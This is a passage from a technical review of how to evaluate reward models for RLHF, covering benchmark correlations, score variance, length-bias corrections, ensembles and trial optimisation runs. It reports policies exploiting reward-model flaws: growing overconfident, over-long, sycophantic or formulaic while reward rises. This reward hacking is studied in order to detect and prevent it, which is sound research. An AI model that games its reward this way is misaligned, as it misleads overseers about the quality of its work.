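Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with the results of both kinds of optimisation. For best-of-n, they drew 16 responses to each prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model that had not yet had preference training. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best response on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. This estimate is much firmer than the one for PPE because it is based on more reward models.

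One experiment used PPO to train policies from the same starting model with 17 of the benchmarked reward models. The benchmark could identify weak reward models, but above a certain score, higher scores didn't lead to better policies. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as a version of Tülu trained with DPO.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores led to much worse policies. In these cases, either the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The difference in origin had the larger effect. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT start from the same base model and differ only in their later training, but reward models built on the Llama version often failed to improve the Tülu policy. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close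 the gap.

Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. For best-of-n sampling, a downloaded reward model may be fine.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually writes, even if it ranks all of them correctly. Because different policies write different responses, a reward model can suit one policy better than another.

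Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses, A, B and C, and two reward models score them:

| Response | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.1 |

Reward model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 67%. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each response has its own logit, a number that determines its probability. The logit rises at a rate equal to the response's current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. For A, the initial rate is 1/3 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.0033 with reward model 1 and 1/3 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.21 with reward model 2. The logit of A, the best response, therefore initially rises about 63 times as fast with reward model 2, even though that model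 is less accurate.

Razin and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound depends on the variance of the scores within each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. It is proportional to this average variance to the power −1/3, so if the average variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients.

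Multiplying reward model 1's scores by 50 would fix the problem in this example. But a single multiplier can't help if scores are well spread on some prompts and nearly equal on others. Rescaling within each prompt, as standard GRPO does, also amplifies noise.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy using several reward models, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the truth. Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training prompts came with the policy's own responses instead of responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth was ArmoRM with its score differences compressed, so its ranking was perfect but its variance was low. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale first. The table leaves out two intermediate mixtures:

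| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed truth | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Truth (ArmoRM) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

ArmoRM's scores were the measure of true quality. Training against a compressed version of those scores raised true quality much more slowly than training against less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained reward models even improved the policy more than ArmoRM itself did. Over longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner with the trained reward models and sometimes fell.

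Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation doesn't mean that inaccurate reward models are preferable, because one of the six was built to be perfectly accurate but train the policy slowly. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

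These results also show that testing a reward model only on other models' responses can hide low accuracy on the policy's own. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses had 76% accuracy on those responses but 59% on the policy's. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses, but their reward models differed only in label noise, which probably affected accuracy on every model's responses similarly.

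### Measuring the spread on the policy's own responses

Measuring the spread takes little compute and no labels. It can use the same samples as the check of the highest-scoring outputs, 64 responses to each of 60 prompts. One can calculate the standard deviation of the 64 scores for each prompt, then look at both the average across prompts and the prompts where the standard deviation is close to zero.

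Raw standard deviations aren't comparable between reward models because each model has its own scale. One remedy is to divide each one by that model's within-prompt spread on a shared set of varied responses, such as the held-out comparisons. For pairs, that spread is the root-mean-square margin divided by √2. Suppose one candidate has a spread of 0.4 on the policy's responses and 2.0 on the held-out set, while another has 0.9 and 1.8. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, so the first candidate separates the policy's responses much less relative to its scale and may teach the policy more slowly.

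A wide spread is useful only if the scores are accurate. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models on several starting policies. One reward model had the highest variance on every policy and produced the largest increase in the score it assigned, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise to match. Which of the four reward models was best also depended on the starting policy, so one should repeat the measurement whenever the policy changes.

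### Errors that do little harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some affect training much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which ones matter.

Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt score 2 on average, and the reward model scores the chosen response −1 and the rejected one 0. The ranking is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training will usually make both responses less likely. The mistake does little harm unless the chosen response is among the best possible. Mistakes on responses the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first.

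Some errors in the reward can even help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, training on the true reward first concentrated the policy on that response and stalled. Training went faster when the reward for the mediocre response was wrongly set to −1.

Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 public reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy had a Spearman correlation with that gain above 0.4, and some correlations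 were negative. The pattern was similar when they used other prompts, another reward model as the truth, or a GPT model as the judge.

Those correlations are much weaker than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The most likely reason is the choice of reward models. Wen and colleagues' ten models had the same architecture and differed only in label noise, so accuracy captured most of the differences between them. Public reward models also differ in their base models, training data and score spreads. Similarly, accuracy predicted Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results less well when they varied the amount of training data instead of the size of the reward model.

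*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings of reward models had Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two other personalised benchmarks did worse. All the coefficients are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. If so, even the highest correlation could easily be due to chance.

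By contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between accuracy and learning in simulated robot tasks. It measured accuracy by how close the predicted rewards were to the true ones. A reward model whose scores all fell in a narrow range would do badly on that measure, but could still have high pairwise accuracy if it ranked the outputs in the right order.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

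Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones do. They saved reward models at different points in training and used them to train small T5 language models with PPO. The task was to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. For all three, a reward model of intermediate accuracy produced the best policy.

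The evidence for a general paradox is weak. Three other reward models judged the policies, and they were hardly more accurate than the best ones under test:

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Judges like these can easily misrank two similar policies. Many reward models have intermediate accuracy and only a few are near the top, so if the judges' scores are noisy, the highest score will often go by chance to a policy trained against a reward model of intermediate accuracy. The reward models also differed in how long they had trained, and longer training may have changed the scale of their scores. Chen and colleagues note that they used only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

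Differences in score spread only partly explain the results. For relevance and completeness, the reward models that produced the best policies had more variable scores than the most accurate reward models, but for factuality their scores were less variable.

In a larger study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) found a similar reversal. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose between two stories. Some judges reasoned before choosing, and others gave only a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the ground truth. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the best policy came from training against the verdict-only judge.

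In a comparison of saved versions of one reasoning judge, the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. A team that keeps only the most accurate version could therefore discard one that would train a better policy.

This result is also limited because the model used as ground truth gave only verdicts, so it may share quirks with the verdict-only judges. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained against verdict-only judges 42 times, which is close to even. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result.

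A policy could also get high ratings from the truth model despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line, which anyone who read a few of them would have noticed.

Higher accuracy is still worth aiming for. It always helps in the noise model, and both Frick and colleagues and Malik and colleagues found that it usually helps in practice. But the experiments suggest keeping several saved versions of a reward model and comparing them on more than accuracy.

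### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, which can also be checked. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two such models that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while the other collapsed.

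| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (human preferences) | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |
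| Policy after training | Improved | Collapsed |

A reward model might score a kind answer above a cold one for an unsound reason, such as the kind answer's use of bullet points. The ranking is correct for that pair, but a policy trained on such scores could learn to write more bullet points instead of kinder answers.

Comparing two reward models can't establish the cause, since they also differ in other ways. Lai and colleagues then trained reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, and these produced better policies than reward models trained on verdicts alone. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so the reasons counted as sound may differ from those a person would accept. A developer can do a small version of this check by reading the reasons behind a few dozen correct verdicts and counting how many mention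 the difference that matters.

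## What can these checks miss, and does a trial optimisation reveal it?

Accuracy, score overlap and the highest-scoring samples show how a reward model scores responses written before optimisation. Optimisation then produces different responses, and the reward model's errors on those are the ones that shape the policy. A trial optimisation is a best-of-n selection or short training run done only to inspect the outputs. It can reveal some of these errors early, which a fixed test set can't, but only in the features someone measures.

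### Reward models that agree on the test set

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built reward models with nearly the same held-out accuracy. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. At the largest of three sizes, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

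When two of these models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time. Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the picks much lower than the model that chose them did, and using larger models did not close this gap. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' scores for the policy's outputs agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

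### Why a low average error isn't enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves, as Lamparth and colleagues report it, that a low expected error in the reward model does not guarantee a policy close to the best one. The mismatch can persist under a KL penalty when the optimised policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

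Suppose a reward model correctly gives 0 to nearly all of a policy's responses, but gives 1.2 to the one in 10,000 that deserves −1. Its average error is 0.00022 points, and a test set of 1,000 comparisons has an 18% chance of containing at least one overrated response. But with β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of an overrated response by e^12, or about 163,000. These responses then make up 94% of its output, and average quality falls from about 0 to −0.94.

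### Four outcomes that look the same on a test set

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens after someone corrects a bias, for example by subtracting a length term from the score. The correction may succeed, it may push the policy towards another spurious feature, which they call reward bias substitution, or it may overcorrect and lower quality without that shift. They prove that a fixed test set can fail to distinguish these outcomes, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in it.

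Their proof uses three features of a response, here called length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only quality matters, but the reward model's score is length + confidence + quality. The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence + quality. On the test set the three features are independent, so the corrected score is uncorrelated with length and the correction appears to work.

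What optimisation does depends on how the features are correlated in the starting policy's responses. If they are normally distributed, adding one point of reward per unit of length shifts the average of every other feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing the reward for length undoes that shift. With β = 1, four starting policies give these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence after correction | Change in quality after correction | Outcome |
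|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the starting policy's longer responses tend to be better, so rewarding length happened to help. In the third row, confidence falls, but it would have risen with a correlation of −0.5. The definition of substitution counts a shift in either direction.

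The four rows differ only in the starting policy. They have the same reward model, correction, test set, true quality and β. Any statistic calculated from the test set, including accuracy and correlation with true quality, therefore has the same value in every row, and adding more test categories wouldn't change that.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are or that test scores are useless as predictors. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum under the KL penalty and that the test responses differ from the starting policy's.

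If the test responses come from the starting policy and β is known, one can estimate the outcome of optimisation without training. Averages over the responses, weighted in proportion to e^(score/β), approximate those of the optimised policy. This works only for light optimisation. If scores within a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, 64 weighted responses are about as informative as 64 × e^(−(s/β)²) unweighted ones. That is about 24 when s = β (a KL divergence of 0.5 nats), but only about one when s = 2β (2 nats).

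According to a second theorem, comparing the policies optimised with and without the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by how those two policies differ. Applying the theorem exactly would require the true quality of the policies' outputs and a complete list of spurious features, and nobody has either.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

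Lamparth and colleagues also produced a substitution in real training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the top Skywork reward model for 600 steps, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They tried three values of λ, with four random seeds each. TriviaQA consists of factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

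| | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (area under the ROC curve) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of correct answers that became wrong after the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

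The penalty shortened responses as intended, and someone who checked only length and MMLU would have judged it a success. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The last row shows no clear change in sycophancy.

The policy became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. Each run had 1,000 questions, so most of that width must come from differences between the four runs.

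The proposed explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. The experiment did not test whether the reward for confident wording drove the change, and it covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Miao and colleagues, in which the same kind of penalty was used with other models and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. The side effect may therefore be hard to predict.

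### A correction that worked only on pooled data

A second experiment re-tested two published corrections for length. Post-hoc reward calibration, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses and subtracts it from the scores. Fein and colleagues instead average the reward model's internal states over long correct answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as a "length direction". They then remove the part of each response's internal state that lies along that direction before the model computes the score.

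For each prompt, the researchers drew 64 responses from a small Llama model and let five reward models pick the best, with and without each correction. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the fitted curve cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Best-of-n sampling responds to the correlation within each prompt, where the results were different:

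| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | With fitted curve | With direction removed | Win rate with fitted curve | Win rate with direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
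| Allen AI's Llama-3.1-8B reward model | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |

The win rates compare the corrected model's picks with the uncorrected model's, adjusted for length. With the fitted curve, all four strong reward models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt, although Allen AI's already did so before the correction. On school mathematics problems, the same method left all five reward models favouring longer responses. Harder problems probably get longer solutions and lower scores, so a curve fitted across problems would attribute the lower scores to length and raise the scores of longer responses to compensate.

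The practical effects were small. Most win rates were within two points of 50%, and on mathematics the fitted curve lowered the selected answers' average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%. Removing the length direction did better overall but made Allen AI's model worse. Fein and Lamparth worked on both that correction and the re-test, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. Twelve found that the optimised policy improved, but they did not track a stated list of other spurious features.

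### Running a trial

The procedure below extends their recommendations.

1. List the features to track before seeing any results. Length, stated confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, along with anything suspicious from the highest-scoring outputs.
2. Choose the starting policy that you will train and, if possible, a second one from a different family of models.
3. Draw 64 responses to each prompt and calculate the features of best-of-n outputs for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64.
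4. If the policy will go through reinforcement learning, do a short run with the planned algorithm and β. Use several seeds and save the policy at regular intervals.
5. At each level of optimisation, measure the features and have an independent judge compare the outputs with the starting policy's.
6. To test a correction, repeat everything with the uncorrected reward model.
7. Plot each measure against the KL divergence and read a sample of outputs from the highest level.

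Step 3 needs only one set of samples, with the 64 responses ranked from lowest score to highest. The probability that the response at rank k has the highest score in a random draw of n is C(k − 1, n − 1)/C(64, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's features by this probability and adding them up gives the expected features of the highest-scoring response for every n.

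One can test the policy's confidence by asking it factual questions and having it state a probability with each answer. One can test for sycophancy by objecting to its correct answers and counting how many it abandons. With best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, a simpler test for sycophancy is to include prompts where the user suggests a wrong answer and count how often the selected response agrees with it.

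The judge should not be trained on the same data as the reward model, because it may then make the same mistakes. One of the judges Eisenstein and colleagues used was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so they added a prompted PaLM 2 model as another judge. If the answers can be checked, checking them is better than using either kind of judge.

In step 6, the two reward models also need a similar spread of scores within each prompt. Subtracting a length term can shrink the spread, which has the same effect as a larger β. The corrected reward model may then look safer only because it changed the policy less.

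### What a trial costs

A trial optimisation can be small. The GRPO runs trained a small set of added weights on a single graphics processor, with one group of four responses per step. Each run generated about 2,400 responses, slightly more than Nemotron 3 Nano's training used in a single step. Evaluating each policy took about 4,200 more responses. The best-of-64 test on 512 AlpacaEval prompts needed about 33,000 responses, though from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

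Comparing policies takes up much of the budget. A win rate measured on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points, so detecting the one- or two-point differences in the re-test takes several thousand comparisons or a more sensitive score. Training every combination of two starting policies, two reward models and four seeds takes 16 runs.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues provide some support for using a smaller policy in the trial. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but quality peaked at a similar KL divergence whatever the policy's size. However, those policies all came from one family, and Malik and colleagues found that results can change with a policy's lineage.

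### What a trial still misses

A trial shows nothing about features that nobody measures. A policy's responses could stay equally long, confident and sycophantic while containing more invented quotations. Averages can also hide a change, for example if half the responses become much longer and half much shorter. If the judge and the reward model both give high scores to the same polished falsehoods, measured quality will rise along with the reward.

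A trial optimisation can also miss problems because it applies less optimisation pressure than full training. Best-of-64 sampling rarely turns up habits that the starting policy almost never shows. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy and gold scores were related in much the same way under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which makes best-of-n a reasonable first test. But a short training run can end while quality is still improving, so the measurements need repeating during the full run.

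### Changing the data

If the fault comes from the comparisons, the most direct fix is to correct them. Relabelling makes sense when people who reread the comparisons behind the fault disagree with the labels, and rebalancing when the labels are right but a feature such as greater length is much more common among chosen responses than rejected ones.

Rebalancing the training data can also remove useful information. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues that balanced the data by length. The correlation between score and length fell, but so did overall accuracy, and errors more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Recent reward models' bias against long correct answers, described earlier, may be another example.

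Adding comparisons can work better than removing them. In 2023, Shen and colleagues further trained a reward model on similar instructions that call for different responses. Its accuracy on ordinary preference tests changed by at most one point, but people rated the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, up from 50.9%. This was a single run, but it shows that a repair can help the policy while barely changing the reward model's accuracy.

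### Correcting the score afterwards

Correcting a finished reward model takes fewer resources than retraining it. Fein and colleagues reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position by removing a direction from the model's internal state, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. For hedging, the corrected models scored direct answers higher when they could distinguish the correct one and hedged answers higher when they couldn't, as desired. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences between language models' writing styles.

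Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change individual neurons instead. They look for neurons whose activity is most strongly correlated with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. Whenever the reward model scores a response, they fix those neurons at their median values. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in another, FsfairX. The table compares accuracy on RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style in the hard comparisons:

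| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Fitted length curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Fixed neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

The two length corrections gain as much accuracy on hard comparisons as they lose on easy ones. Fixing neurons avoids this trade-off largely because it changes little. When labelling new training pairs, FsfairX chose the longer response 63.2% of the time before the neuron fix and 63.4% after it.

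Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward models to label data for DPO training of two language models. With the neurons fixed, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the ordinary win rate rose in three. The fixed length penalty raised the adjusted rate more but lowered the ordinary rate in all four. All the judges were language models, and these results don't show that the gains carry over to PPO or GRPO.

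The same experiments may contain a case of substitution. When GRM labelled the data for Gemma 2 with a length penalty, the trained model's answers became 22% shorter but averaged 0.66 exclamation marks instead of 0.50, an increase small enough to be noise. A length correction may also fail to prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that adding one to methods such as DPO did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

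If quality falls after a correction, it is worth trying the correction at a quarter, half and three-quarters strength. If quality improves at one of these settings, the full correction was too large. If none of them helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and reducing its influence further won't solve the problem.

### Combining reward models

Averaging several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time and found these combinations more robust than single models. Combining models with different pretraining worked better than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning, but such models take much more compute to train.

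Some ways of combining scores can mislead because each reward model has its own arbitrary baseline for every prompt. For example, if one model scores two responses 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 2, taking the lower score for each response gives 1 and 2, so only the second model's scores count. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that pulls the scores for each pair of responses towards zero. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt would also help. A plain average doesn't have this problem, because the baselines shift the scores of all responses to a prompt equally.

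Combining reward models can't remove mistakes they all share. In the same study, summaries still became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for general quality, and assistants overused stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. If the reward models have no shared bias, the loss in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so halving it takes four times as many models. If they share a bias, adding models brings the policy closer to the optimum for the biased score.

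*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of this. A policy learned school mathematics from the combined judgement of several language models. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator. A trial that stopped while accuracy was still improving would not have revealed the problem.

### Limiting optimisation

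The remaining option is to keep the reward model and optimise less. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on what a set of comparisons can support. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most:

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

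The K comes from how far a policy can raise the average of a normal variable while staying within the budget. The logarithm comes from choosing the best of a limited number of responses, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and only a share p of those suits the prompt. The bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, so a better reward-model architecture can't avoid it.

With 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 nats if p = 1% and 5.3 if p = 0.1%. Best-of-64 sampling, at 3.2 nats or less, stays below both, while long reinforcement-learning runs can go well past them. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for judging how the budget should grow with data than for deciding when to stop. The trial estimates the budget more directly, by measuring the KL divergence at which independently judged quality stops rising.

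Stopping there leaves the fault in the reward model. That is reasonable if the policy has already improved enough by that point, but if the fault appears at low KL divergence, the policy can improve only a little before the fault does harm.
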